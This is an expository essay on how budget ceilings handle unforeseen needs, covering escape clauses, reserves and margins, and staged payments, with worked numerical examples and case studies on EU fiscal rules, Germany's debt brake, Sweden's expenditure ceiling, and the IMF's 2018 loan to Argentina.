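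Suppose an agency needs between €50 million and €150 million, with every amount equally likely, and always wants €10 million more than it needs. An error of €10 million in either direction does €1 million of harm, and the harm grows with the square of the error. If a review costs €1.2 million, an ordinary escape clause isn't worth having. But the funder could let the agency spend up to €90 million, or between €130 million and €140 million, without a review, and require one for anything in between. An agency that needs €95 million would like €105 million, but a review would reveal that it needs less. Since €130 million is far more than it wants, it settles for €90 million. The funder pays to review only agencies that need between €100 million and €120 million. Across needs from €80 million to €120 million, the average cost falls from €1 million to €0.85 million.

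It is hard to get the agencies in the middle to accept a review. If an agency that needs €118 million expected to get exactly that after a review, it would skip the review and take €130 million. The funder therefore has to promise it €126 million, and pay that much even after learning that it is too much. Few funders could keep such a promise. Halac and Yared found that if the funder can't commit to amounts it will later regret, the cap with an escape clause is again the best rule, as long as reviewing is worthwhile at all.

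A funder without that commitment will also review more agencies than it wants to. In the relief example with a 50% cap, it intends to review only agencies with need above 1.2. But agencies with need between 1 and 1.2 also deserve a little more than 50%, and the funder will find it hard to punish them for saying so. If it can't, half of all agencies will ask for a review instead of 30%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), Halac and Yared suggest that such a funder may want to make applicants bear part of the cost. Tedious paperwork may therefore be useful if it deters agencies that would gain little from a review.

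The earlier version also discusses weaker checks. Random reviews could cost very little, because a large enough penalty deters lying even when the funder checks few claims. If an agency gains €500,000 from a lie and the funder checks one claim in a hundred, a penalty of about €50 million is enough to keep every agency honest. But few agencies could pay that much, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the funder was really choosing at random. If reviews are inaccurate enough, they can deter requests only by being unpleasant, which makes them a form of money burning.

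### How companies divide up capital

Division managers in a company usually know more about their projects than head office does, and they tend to like running large divisions. In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) modelled a manager with one project who always wants more money for it. Head office sets an initial limit, and the manager can ask for more at the risk of an audit. Head office audits these requests at random, so it pays to check only some of them. Even under the best procedure, highly productive projects can get too little money and unproductive ones too much.

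This manager is more biased than the relief agency, which wants too much but not an unlimited amount. A manager who always wants more will spend up to any limit, so head office gains nothing by allowing a range of choices below it. For this extreme case, Halac and Yared found that the cap with an escape clause is the best rule whenever audits cost little enough to be worthwhile.

Harris and Raviv later extended their model to two projects and found that a single limit should cover both. In *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), they explain delegation as a way to save on investigations, so head office should delegate more to the manager when investigations are expensive.

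Real managers propose projects year after year. In *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, Malenko (2018) studied a manager whose projects arrive at random times. He found that head office should give the manager a spending account and keep topping it up, but should audit any project above a set size and pay for it separately.

Suppose the account holds €5 million and the dividing line is €2 million. The manager can start a €1 million project without asking anyone, which leaves €4 million. If a project deserves €3 million, the manager sends it to head office, which audits it and pays the full €3 million. The account stays at €5 million because the audit already prevents exaggeration. Head office audits the project even though the account could cover it, because spending €3 million from the account would leave the manager too little for later projects, and that would cost the company more than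 the audit.

For small projects, the shrinking balance discourages waste as an audit would, because a manager who wastes money today has less for tomorrow. This works only if the manager loses nothing by waiting, so the account has to grow at a rate that matches the manager's impatience. If the manager values €1.10 next year the same as €1 now, each unspent euro should grow to €1.10 over the year. Most US agencies, by contrast, face a September deadline, after which unspent money is worth nothing to them.

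Malenko's basic model assumes that head office can keep its promises for years and never sees how well finished projects turned out. If it can see the results, even roughly, it should top up the account according to the manager's performance. If it has several kinds of audit, it should use the more thorough and expensive kinds for the largest projects and share the cost of medium-sized projects with the manager.

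### Penalties in place of reviews

No one can verify how urgent a national government thinks its needs are, and a government can usually borrow past its own limit if it wants to. The remaining option is to penalize breaches. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, looked for the best limit when the only tool is a penalty that has a maximum size and hurts the public as well as the government, such as higher interest rates after a breach. They cite research finding that EU countries that broke the rules paid 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more to borrow, relative to a benchmark, than those that complied.

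Under a condition that many common distributions of need satisfy, the best rule is a single limit with the largest possible penalty for any breach, even though lighter penalties for small breaches may seem fairer. Unlike the charity's payment for extra shelter beds, which went to the city, a penalty of this kind destroys something of value every time the public has to impose it. The largest penalty deters the most breaches, whereas a light one would tempt governments with only moderate need to break the limit and accept the penalty.

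In the relief example, suppose an agency that exceeds the 55.6% cap suffers a penalty. The neediest agency will obey the cap only if the penalty hurts as much as losing about 5.4% of next year's money. If the largest possible penalty is equivalent to losing only 3%, the funder can either raise the cap to about 58.1%, which even the neediest agency will obey, or set a lower cap and let the neediest agencies break it and take the penalty. The lower cap imposes more discipline on everyone else, but the public bears part of every penalty. Halac and Yared found that tolerating breaches is best only if the available penalties are weak and extreme need is rare. If extreme need is common, the cap should be loose enough that fewer governments have to break it.

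According to International Monetary Fund (IMF) research, governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time. On this theory, a breach in a terrible year doesn't prove that the limit was bad. But breaches are more common in countries with weak legal and political institutions, which suggests that many breaches reflect poor enforcement more than good design. The theory also implies that a country that strengthens its enforcement, for example by setting up an independent fiscal watchdog, should tighten its limit at the same time.

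If no outsider can penalize a breach, the punishment may still come from what later governments do. Halac and Yared (2019) found that it can take the form of a period of overspending. Something similar happened in Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration kept ignoring it.

### What a good clause should contain

In 2020, as the pandemic pushed governments past their limits, Gbohoui and Medas, in *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, set out for the IMF what a well-designed escape clause should specify:

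- a short, clear list of events that justify using it, preferably with numerical thresholds;
- who has the authority to activate it;
- how long it lasts and how the government will return to the rule;
- who monitors its use;
- how the government will explain it to the public and to lenders.

The events that trigger an escape clause should be outside the government's control, because a government that could cause such an event could escape the ceiling whenever it liked. The extra spending should be no larger than the event requires.

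Escape clauses differ most in how governments get back to the limit. Panama's clause gave the government three years to return and did not require it to make up for the extra borrowing. Switzerland records the extra spending in a separate account, which the government must bring back to zero over the next six years by running surpluses. This penalty gives a government that doesn't need the money a reason not to spend it.

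A clause can also be so strict that governments bypass it in a crisis. Panama's would have allowed an extra deficit of 2% of national income in 2020, but its legislature passed a new law to allow more. Peru's government suspended its rule by decree for two years, and so avoided the conditions that its clause would have set for returning to the rule.

### The EU's pandemic clause

In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the EU activated a general escape clause that suspended the budget adjustments its members owed under the fiscal rules. The pandemic was easy to verify, and no government could have fabricated it to avoid a deficit limit. Gbohoui and Medas reported forecasts that deficits in advanced economies would rise that year by an average of 7.7% of national income.

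The end of the clause was much harder to define. The EU set no date for returning to the rules and made the return depend on conditions, which was reasonable when nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. The clause stayed in force until the end of 2023. The 3% limit on deficits remained, but in April 2024 the EU adopted new rules for how quickly governments must approach it.

### The EU's defence clauses

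In July 2025, the EU activated a separate national clause for 15 countries that wanted to spend more on defence, according to Topky.sk's *Ministri financií EÚ odobrili únikovú doložku pre výdavky v oblasti obrany*. Spain's activation in June 2026 brought the total to 18, according to The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats*, and Italy became the nineteenth in November. Until 2028, each country can exceed its agreed spending path by up to 1.5% of national income a year for defence, while all its other spending stays under the normal rules.

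The Council gave heightened geopolitical tensions as the reason. These are outside any one member's control, but no statistic can confirm how large the threat is or when it has passed. The EU ties each country's allowance to the measured rise in its defence spending since a base year. It therefore checks that the money went to defence, but not how much more defence the country needed. The check is useful against a government that would rather spend on something else, but not against one that wants too much defence or pays too much for it.

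The list of events that justify using the clause has also grown. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, announced that countries could use the clause for energy investments too. *EU extends defense fiscal flexibility to energy investments* (Çakırtekin, 2026) reports that he said the few countries already using the full 1.5% could go beyond it after a further check on their debt. For the rest, energy spending has to fit within the 1.5%, with a limit of 0.3% in any year and 0.6% over three years. According to WAM's *European Commission extends flexibility for spending on energy security* (2026), governments must have decided on the measures after 28 February 2026 and pay for them with national money, and the European Commission judges each measure separately.

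Italy applied to use the escape clause on 11 September, and within a month the Commission concluded that the extra spending would not endanger Italy's finances over the medium term, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). Italy plans to use up to 0.6% of national income in both 2027 and 2028, half for defence and half for energy. It must report twice a year, and the Commission will check afterwards what Italy spent on each energy measure, according to Teleborsa's *Ecofin, via libera alla clausola nazionale per l'Italia* (2026). This resembles an audit of large projects, except that most of the checking comes after Italy has spent the money, when a refusal is harder.

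The limit is not due to return until after 2028. Even then, countries can count equipment that arrives later if they signed the contract by the end of 2028. Unlike Switzerland, the EU will not record Italy's permitted overspending as a debt to work off, but Italy will still have to return to a sustainable path. The Commission projects that if Italy used the full 1.5%, its deficit in 2028 would be 1.1% of national income higher than on the path agreed in 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia*. Italy has promised to make the further adjustment in its next budget plan.

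Heimberger (2026), in *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*, expects strong pressure for cuts to return in 2029, and thinks that social protection, about 40% of government spending in the EU, is most exposed. He describes the rise in defence spending as structural. If he is right, an escape clause is unsuitable because the spending will have to continue after the clause expires. The case for using one anyway is that it gives governments four years to make room in their budgets. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, said in November that governments must adapt their budgets gradually while the clause lasts. A government that waits until 2028 to start will have gained very little from the extra time.

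### Germany's debt brake

Germany's constitution limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for booms and recessions, to 0.35% of national income. Until 2010, the government could exceed its fiscal limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could mean almost any recession. The clause that replaced it covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and seriously damage its finances. Parliament has to approve its use, as it did in 2020, and adopt a repayment plan. The clause therefore meets most of the IMF's tests, although it only requires repayment within a "reasonable" time.

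In spring 2025, Germany's outgoing parliament exempted most defence spending from the debt brake, with votes from the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens, according to *Atmende Schuldenbremse* in the right-wing weekly Junge Freiheit. The government can also borrow for infrastructure through a separate budget outside the limit. Russia's threat to Europe may well justify the defence spending, but the defence exemption doesn't require anyone to show each year that the threat remains. It is permanent, without the end date and repayment plan that an emergency suspension would need.

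Germany's debt was 63.5% of national income in mid-2026 and on course for about 80%, according to *Expertenkommission legt zwei Reformmodelle für Schuldenbremse vor* (2026). A commission of 15 politicians and academics, which the finance minister had set up to reform the debt brake, mostly agreed that defence should come back under the limit, but could not agree on how. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Reform der Schuldenbremse* reported that by July 2026 the commission was preparing to submit three proposals. The Christian Democrats' side wanted to bring defence back in steps between 2029 and 2035. The Social Democrats' side wanted to take until 2040 and to allow extra borrowing of 0.8% of national income a year for investment.

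The members found some common ground on emergencies. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Expertenkommission erwägt atmende Schuldenbremse* (2026), they proposed new transition rules for the years after a suspension, so that a government would not have to make abrupt cuts as soon as a crisis ended. Such rules would make returning to the limit less painful and probably more likely, but governments would also have less reason to avoid declaring an emergency.

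Bringing defence back under the borrowing limit would cut the federal government's room to borrow by more than €100 billion a year, compared with tax revenue of a little over €400 billion. It would also require a two-thirds vote in parliament to change the constitution, and the three parties that passed the exemption no longer have enough seats to do that on their own.

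## Reserves and margins in multi-year budgets

A government can meet many unexpected needs without declaring an emergency or amending its constitution if it plans to spend less than its ceiling allows or keeps extra money that it can release above the ceiling. Sweden relies mainly on room below its ceiling, and the European Union relies heavily on money above its own. Both have found it hard to save these margins and reserves for unexpected needs.

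### Room below the ceiling or money above it

Suppose a government's programmes will cost 100 next year, and surprises will add between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. The government could set a ceiling of 110 and leave 10 unallocated, which budget officials call a margin. Or it could set the ceiling at 100 and create what the EU calls a special instrument, which lets it spend up to 10 above the ceiling if parliament agrees that the need is unforeseen. It can spend at most 110 in both cases.

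A margin is quick to use because it is already inside the limit. But ministers with a spending bias can also use it for things they already wanted. If they commit half of it to new programmes before the year begins, 5 is left, and surprises will exceed that half the time. The average shortage is 1.25. If each missing unit does a net harm of 3, as in the relief agency example, the average harm is 3.75.

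With the special instrument, the full 10 is still available when the year begins, but payments have to wait for a vote. Surprises cost 5 on average, so the special instrument does less harm if delaying a payment does less than 0.75 of harm per unit, a quarter of the harm of never paying. This ignores any good that the extra programmes do. Rebuilding a road can usually wait for a vote, but unemployment benefits can't.

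A margin loosens the limit on ordinary spending, but the ceiling still shows the most the government can spend. A special instrument keeps the limit on ordinary spending tight, but the most the government can spend is then the ceiling plus every instrument above it, and it can create another instrument whenever it runs short.

Margins need to be wider for distant years because forecasts get worse. If the errors in different years are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their combined spread grows with the square root of the number of years. A 1% margin for one year then gives the same protection as 1.4% for two years, 1.7% for three and 2% for four. If the errors persist, as when a war raises costs year after year, the margin may have to grow in proportion to the number of years, to 4% for four.

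By the same arithmetic, four equally uncertain budgets with unrelated surprises need only half as much money in one shared reserve as in four separate ones. The saving disappears if all four are hit by surprises at once, and no budget is guaranteed its share of the reserve.

### Sweden's ceiling and how often it has moved

Sweden introduced its expenditure ceiling in 1997, after a crisis in its public finances. The ceiling covers old-age pensions and all central government spending except interest on the debt. Each autumn, the government proposes a nominal ceiling for the third year ahead, and parliament sets it. *The Fiscal Policy Framework* (Swedish Government, 2025) explains that one purpose of the ceiling is to separate the decision on how much the state can spend from the debate over what it should spend on.

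The government's guideline is a margin of at least 1% of spending for the current year, 1.5% for the next, 2% for the year after and 3% for the third year ahead. This is more than would be needed if forecast errors were unrelated from year to year and less than if they persisted fully, which seems sensible.

As a year approaches, the government needs a smaller margin and can spend the difference, provided that it also meets its target for the budget balance. If spending is SEK 1,900 billion, reducing the margin from 3% to 1% frees SEK 38 billion. The framework therefore allows some of the planned spending from margins that critics object to. It also gives a government that wants to spend more later a reason to set a generous ceiling now.

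The Swedish Government's *The Swedish Fiscal Policy Framework* (2018) described leaving ceilings unchanged as established practice. It mentioned only a few exceptions, such as a cut after the change of government in 2006 and an increase after the one in 2014. The 2025 version allows ceilings to be changed in "exceptional circumstances" and adds the pandemic and support for Ukraine to the exceptions.

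Exceptional changes to Sweden's ceilings have become normal. Figures in the Swedish Government's spring budget bill, *2026 års ekonomiska vårproposition* (2026), show that parliament changed every ceiling from 2019 to 2027 for policy reasons, lowering the one for 2019 and raising all the others.

| Year | Original ceiling (SEK billion) | Final ceiling | Spending | Spending above original ceiling |
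|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,402 | 1,351 | 1,308 | None |
| 2020 | 1,481 | 1,743 | 1,501 | 20 |
| 2021 | 1,436 | 1,695 | 1,551 | 115 |
| 2022 | 1,504 | 1,634 | 1,559 | 55 |
| 2023 | 1,541 | 1,665 | 1,575 | 34 |
| 2024 | 1,599 | 1,747 | 1,686 | 87 |
| 2025 | 1,831 | 1,856 | 1,759 | None |

The original ceilings in the table include later corrections for changes in accounting. Spending stayed below the final ceiling every year, but it would have exceeded the original ceiling in every year from 2020 to 2024.

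The increases were also far larger than the state turned out to need. Over those five years, parliament raised the ceilings by a total of SEK 923 billion, but spending exceeded the original ceilings by only SEK 311 billion. In 2020, when nobody knew what the pandemic would cost, it made sense to raise the ceiling by more than might be needed. The increase for 2024 is harder to defend as a response to a surprise, because it came in the budget for 2023 and was meant to make room for a new government's reforms.

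Such changes are to be expected when ceilings last longer than the governments that set them. Sweden votes every four years, so half of the ceilings apply after the next election. If a new government could not change them, the previous one would have decided how much it could spend.

### When the margin is too wide

In its budget for 2026, the government raised the ceiling by SEK 37 billion for that year and by SEK 66 billion for 2027, to cover new defence spending and aid to Ukraine. *Regeringens tillämpning av det finanspolitiska ramverket 2025* (2025), a report by the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, found these increases generous, because SEK 24 billion and SEK 32 billion would have been enough. Without any increase, the margins would have been only SEK 4 billion and SEK 7 billion, well below the guideline, so the government had to either raise the ceilings or cut spending.

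The auditors at Riksrevisionen worry most that a ceiling with a wide margin no longer forces ministers to choose. The margin for 2028 is SEK 169 billion, or 8.7% of planned spending. They calculated that if the government used all the room under the ceiling that it safely could that year and still balanced the budget, it would have to raise revenue by 2.4% of national income. The budget did not mention this. The Fiscal Policy Council, an official watchdog, also thinks the ceiling is unlikely to restrain spending in the next few years.

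The Swedish Government replies that choosing the level is a political decision that no formula can make. It adds that new measures must fit the target for the budget balance even when there is room under the ceiling. This answer is fair for most spending but weaker for defence and Ukraine. Neither limit restrains spending on them, because a cross-party agreement lets it exceed the balance target until 2034 and raises the ceiling to match. Unlike Germany's exemption for defence, Sweden's has an end date, and the parties must reassess the threat by 2030.

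### Spending through the tax system

A government can also get around a spending ceiling by collecting less tax. If it gives employers SEK 10 billion in grants for hiring young people, it uses up SEK 10 billion of room under the ceiling. If it instead credits the same sum to the employers' tax accounts, the budget balance worsens just as much, but the support appears as lower revenue and uses none of the room. Swedish governments paid some support to employers and municipalities this way in the early 2000s.

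The Budget Act now forbids the government from recording spending as negative revenue. If new support goes through tax accounts, the government is supposed to propose lowering the ceiling by the same amount, so that it gains no extra room to spend. Ordinary tax cuts remain outside the ceiling. In April 2026, Sweden halved its value-added tax on food, which helps households much as a cash benefit would. The government has to report tax breaks to parliament every year, but only the balance target limits them.

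### The EU's seven-year budget

The EU's multiannual financial framework sets a yearly commitment ceiling for each broad category of spending, called a heading. All member governments must agree to the framework, and the European Parliament must consent. For 2021 to 2027, the ceilings capped total commitments at €1,074.3 billion in 2018 prices. EU laws then allocated most of that money to particular programmes for the whole seven years, which left small margins below the ceilings.

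The EU set up several special instruments to fund spending above the ceilings. Some had a set purpose, such as disaster relief, help for laid-off workers, or the costs of Brexit. The Flexibility Instrument could pay for any unforeseen need but held only €915 million a year in 2018 prices. The Single Margin Instrument let the EU use amounts left unused under earlier ceilings.

The EU budget's instruments for unforeseen needs were nearly used up by June 2023, less than halfway through the budget period. Russia had invaded Ukraine, migration costs had grown, and higher interest rates had made the EU's pandemic debt more expensive. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation laying down the multiannual financial framework* (2025), neither the ceilings nor the "quasi-exhausted" instruments could cover the new needs and the EU's existing legal obligations.

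The Commission proposed a revision that month, but Hungary blocked a deal in December, and the change became law only on 29 February 2024. It provided €64.6 billion:

- €50 billion for Ukraine, made up of €33 billion in loans and €17 billion in grants;
- €9.6 billion for migration and for countries outside the EU;
- €1.5 billion for defence;
- €3.5 billion for the Flexibility Instrument and for disaster and emergency aid.

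Cuts to other programmes, including research, provided €10.6 billion of the revision's funding. Without the loans and the cuts, the new money was €21 billion. The revision was the first to raise the long-term budget's spending ceilings, but most of the money was budgeted above them. The grants to Ukraine, for example, came from a new special instrument called the Ukraine Reserve.

The current framework still has a year to run. Negotiators have agreed a budget of about €199.7 billion for 2027, which leaves some room if the crises in Ukraine or the Middle East worsen, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС договори бюджет от 199,7 млрд. евро за 2027 г*. In November 2026, the Commission also proposed lending Ukraine up to another €45 billion, which would require amending the framework again.

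### The proposal for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed a larger and more flexible framework, with commitments of €1,763 billion in 2025 prices, or 1.26% of the EU's national income. Its *A dynamic EU Budget for the priorities of the future* (2025) argues that the EU's past responses to crises were too often "ad hoc and improvised". The Commission wants to leave more money unprogrammed at the start and use only four headings, so that the EU can move money more easily between purposes.

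The Flexibility Instrument would receive €2 billion a year, plus the value of commitments that the EU had cancelled two years earlier and of the fines it had collected that year. Unspent money could be carried forward until 2034, which avoids a rush to spend at the end of the year. But fines and cancelled commitments have little to do with how much the EU will need, so the instrument could be small in a year when needs are high.

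The Single Margin Instrument would pool unused room from earlier years across all policy areas. If that room ran out, a last-resort margin could provide up to 0.04% of national income, roughly €8 billion a year.

The Commission also wants to change how the ceilings follow prices. They would still rise by 2% if forecast inflation was between 1% and 3%, but would follow the forecast outside that range. This would prevent the losses that the fixed 2% caused when prices rose quickly. It would also create a jump at the edge of the range, where a forecast of 3.1% instead of 3% would add almost €3 billion to an average year's ceiling.

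For severe crises, the Commission proposed borrowing up to about €400 billion to lend to member states. Loans do not count towards the spending ceilings. If a borrower fails to repay, the EU can exceed the ceilings to cover the debt, up to a separate, higher limit on what it may collect from its members. The EU can therefore lend large sums quickly without raising the spending ceilings. Loans help less if a country already has too much debt, and they expose the EU to a risk of default that the ceilings do not reflect.

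The Ukraine Reserve would again sit above the ceilings. A compromise text from António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, allows it up to €88.9 billion in 2025 prices, according to Libnanews' *European Council*. That is more than six times the Flexibility Instrument's fixed amount over seven years. Ukraine's need for money in 2028 is no surprise, although its size is very uncertain. A separate reserve keeps this need from crowding out other programmes or from exhausting the general instruments, as happened by 2023. But it also puts a large, foreseeable expense outside the ceilings, where it doesn't have to compete with other spending.

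### Who gains and loses from flexibility

A region planning a railway wants to know now how much money it will get in 2032, and a seven-year allocation fixes that amount. Unprogrammed money gives the region only a chance of funding. It is worth more to people whose needs don't exist yet, such as the victims of a flood in 2031, but they can't lobby for it. Governments can also present a fixed allocation agreed at a summit as a success, which they can't do with their share of a reserve. Reserves are therefore likely to be smaller than the need for them justifies.

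Under the proposal, Parliament and the Council would still have to approve each use of the Flexibility Instrument and the last-resort margin in the yearly budget. Parliament could gain influence because it would vote on money that seven-year programmes now allocate in advance.

Parliament could lose influence over how large parts of the budget are divided. The Commission wants to merge 14 funds, including those for farming and poorer regions, into national plans worth €865 billion, which each government would agree with the Commission. Parliament rejected a single plan per country as the model for this spending in a resolution of May 2025, before the proposal appeared. A government could move money from farming to border control more easily within one plan than between two funds with separate laws, but Parliament would have less say in the choice.

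In public, leaders have argued mostly about the total and how to divide it. In October, the Irish presidency suggested €1.62 trillion, which Sweden's prime minister called "too big and too expensive", according to Fakti.bg's *EU ends Brussels summit without budget deal*. Costa's text of 21 November cut the total to €1.582 trillion, 10.2% below the Commission's figure, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Most governments also insisted on protecting money for farming and poorer regions. A smaller total with large protected shares would probably leave less for unforeseen needs.

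EU leaders ended more than 12 hours of talks on the seven-year budget on 27 November without agreement and will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*. Germany and Sweden want a smaller budget with more emphasis on defence, while Spain and Italy want more for farming and regional development. If the leaders don't agree by the end of 2027, the EU treaty extends that year's ceilings. But many programmes need new laws before they can spend, so recipients could still face a gap in funding.

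### Sweden and the EU compared

The harder a ceiling is to change, the more room it should leave for unexpected needs. Sweden and the EU have done nearly the opposite. A simple majority in one parliament can raise Sweden's ceiling as part of an ordinary budget, yet Sweden aims for a margin of at least 3% three years ahead and often has much more. The EU needs every government's agreement to change its ceiling, and its last big revision took eight months. But the Flexibility Instrument's proposed €2 billion a year is only about 0.8% of an average year's ceiling. The pooled margins would add an amount that depends on what earlier budgets leave unspent.

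The EU has some reason to keep a narrower margin than Sweden. Sweden's ceiling covers unemployment benefits and pensions, which the state must pay whatever they cost, while the EU spends mostly on programmes whose size it has chosen. The EU also promises sums to particular recipients for seven years, and each euro it holds back makes those promises smaller. Sweden fixes only a total, which parliament divides anew each year, so a wide margin doesn't take money from anyone who was already counting on it.

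The Swedish and EU ceilings also fail in different ways. Sweden has changed its ceiling so often, and left such wide margins under it, that it has recently done little to restrain spending. The EU's ceilings have stayed much firmer, but the EU has met new needs outside them. In 2026, it arranged a €90 billion loan for Ukraine through a group of 24 member states, because not all 27 would take part.

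## Money released in instalments after review

A funder can also keep the ceiling on a commitment unchanged and pay in instalments, so that the total it pays depends on what it learns.

### What staging is worth

Suppose a project costs €100 million and has a 40% chance of being worth €200 million and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. A funder that pays the whole cost at the start gets back €80 million on average, which is €20 million less than it spent, so it should turn the project down.

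Now suppose the first €20 million pays for a pilot that shows whether the project will work. The funder always spends the 20, but it spends the other 80 only if the pilot succeeds:

average gain = −20 + 0.4 × (200 − 80) = 28

The improvement of 48 comes entirely from the 60% of cases in which the funder stops and keeps the 80.

Delay reduces this gain. If waiting for the pilot lowers the value of a successful project by D, the average gain is 28 − 0.4D, which reaches zero when D is 70. The project is therefore no longer worth starting if the delay cuts that value from 200 to less than 130.

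The pilot also has to be cheap and fairly accurate. If the funder pays F before it learns anything, the average gain is 40 − 0.6F, which falls to zero when F is about 67. With a first payment of 20 and a pilot that is right only 80% of the time, the gain drops to 8.8, because the funder abandons some good projects and finishes some worthless ones. At that first payment, the funder loses money on average if the pilot is right less than about 71% of the time.

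Releasing money in instalments works only if the funder is willing to stop paying. Stopping is easy here because a failed project is worth nothing even when finished, unlike the poor projects in the soft budget constraint problem.

### Need and performance

Before each payment, reviewers can check whether the need has changed or whether the recipient has done what it promised. These two criteria can conflict. If a drought halves a country's exports and its government misses its deficit target, the country needs more money, but reviewers judging its performance would withhold the next payment.

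A recipient has a reason to exaggerate its troubles when the funder reviews need, and to negotiate easy targets and hide its failures when the funder reviews performance. A funder that mixes the two reviews should at least know whether it is changing a payment because of need or performance.

### How an IMF programme works

The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, and its reviews cover both questions. Its Executive Board first approves the total a country may borrow, called access. The Board measures access against the country's quota, which is roughly its share of the IMF's capital. When Argentina asked for help in 2018, the normal limits were 145% of quota in any 12 months and 435% in total, and a larger loan had to meet four extra criteria.

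The Board also sets the schedule of payments, called phasing, and reviews the programme before most payments. The most important conditions are performance criteria, such as a limit on the budget deficit. The IMF's guidelines allow conditions on outcomes or on actions. A government controls its actions fairly well, but a recession can make it miss a required outcome through no fault of its own.

If a country misses a numerical criterion, the IMF may grant a waiver and pay anyway, provided it still expects the programme to succeed. The miss might be small or temporary, or the government may already be correcting it. An IMF review in 2005 found that waivers for structural criteria, which cover reforms such as new laws, had not become less common, but that governments had become better at completing the reforms after getting a waiver.

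The Board can also raise the total during the programme, which the IMF calls augmentation. Total access is therefore an adjustable ceiling, and a country in trouble may receive a smaller instalment or a larger loan.

### Argentina's loan in 2018

In June 2018, with investors pulling their money out of Argentina, the IMF approved a three-year programme of about $50 billion, 11 times the country's quota. It was the largest loan of its kind the IMF had ever approved. According to the IMF's own evaluation of the programme, *Argentina* (2021), the country drew $15 billion immediately. The other $35 billion, meant mainly to reassure investors, would become available evenly over twelve quarterly reviews, or about $2.9 billion each time.

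The IMF's loan did not reassure investors. By the first review, the peso had fallen sharply and Argentina had missed its monetary targets. In October, the IMF raised the total loan to about $57 billion, nearly 13 times Argentina's quota, and brought most of the payments forward. About $51 billion would be available by the third quarter of 2019, just before a presidential election. In return, the government promised to cut its deficit faster and adopt a simpler monetary policy.

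At the next three reviews, Argentina had met its numerical targets or was on course to meet them, so the IMF kept paying. But meeting the targets was little evidence that the programme was achieving its purpose. Inflation began rising again in early 2019, and investors would lend to the government only for short periods at high rates. In August, the president did badly in primary elections, investors pulled out again and the programme collapsed. By then inflation was 54%, three times the rate projected in the original programme.

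The IMF had completed only four of the twelve reviews but had paid Argentina about $45 billion, nearly four-fifths of the total. Under the original schedule, Argentina could have drawn at most about $27 billion by the fourth review. Bringing the payments forward had released most of the money that was supposed to depend on later reviews. According to the evaluation, this may also have reduced the IMF's leverage to secure reforms.

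The evaluation concluded that the IMF had followed its rules but that the programme had failed to restore confidence or growth. The IMF had accepted the government's optimistic forecasts and its refusal to consider restructuring its debt or restricting capital flows. At the first review, the IMF still believed Argentina had a temporary shortage of cash, so it treated the bad results as a reason to lend more and sooner. If the problem was instead that investors doubted Argentina could ever repay, a bigger loan could only postpone the problem.

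A slower schedule might not have saved the programme. Even the enlarged loan did not cover everything Argentina had to repay, so withholding money could have brought on the crisis earlier. The evaluation notes that a lender that pulls out may appear to have caused the collapse. It recommends that for high-risk programmes, the IMF and the government agree in advance on a contingency plan and the events that would trigger it. IMF staff began work on such a plan soon after the loan was approved, but they reached an understanding with the government only in July 2019, a month before the programme ended.

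The IMF's independent evaluators found no evidence that the IMF had broken its criteria for very large loans when it lent to Argentina in 2018, but they judged the criteria too vague to restrain it (De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía, 2024, *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina*). A review with such vague criteria can hardly stop a payment. Some IMF staff thought that the IMF had decided to lend first and justified the decision afterwards.

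Argentina got another IMF programme in 2022. According to the IMF's *Argentina* (2025), it needed the money partly because it owed the IMF large repayments.

### Fixed and variable tranches

The EU gives some countries budget support, which it pays directly into the national treasury, often in fixed and variable tranches. It pays a fixed tranche in full or not at all, depending on general conditions such as stable economic policy and sound management of public money. If those conditions hold, it can pay a variable tranche in part, according to how far the government has met specific targets.

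Suppose a country can get €50 million a year, with €30 million in a fixed tranche and €20 million in a variable one that depends on four targets worth €5 million each. The country has a 75% chance of meeting each target, independently of the others. If it meets the general conditions, it gets €45 million a year on average and never less than €30 million. If the whole €50 million depended on meeting all four targets, it would get the full amount in about one year in three and nothing in the other years.

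Small penalties are also easier to carry out. A donor may be reluctant to withhold €50 million over school enrolment, but it can withhold €5 million without causing a budget crisis. However, €5 million may not persuade a government to confront a powerful interest group.

Targets for variable tranches can measure actions, such as passing a law, or results, such as the share of children in school. The European Commission began trying to tie more of its aid to results in the late 1990s. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, cites an early review which found that the Commission still wasn't using measures of final goals, such as reducing poverty.

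### The Ukraine Facility

The EU pays out the €50 billion from its 2024 budget revision through the Ukraine Facility, which works much like a series of large variable tranches. According to Euromaidan Press' *EU approves nearly €2.8 billion for Ukraine after positive assessment* (2026), more than €38 billion of it supports the Ukraine Plan, a timetable of reforms and investments, and the EU pays quarterly as Ukraine completes the steps.

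Ukraine had to complete 16 steps by the end of March 2025 to receive the full fourth payment. It finished 13 and asked for a partial payment in June. The Commission then proposed €3.05 billion instead of the planned €4.5 billion, the Kyiv Independent reported in *EU cuts next Ukraine Facility aid tranche over delayed reforms*. The unfinished steps concerned decentralisation, the agency that traces assets, and the selection of judges for the anti-corruption court, according to Bulin's *Ukraine will receive a reduced tranche under the Ukraine Facility program*.

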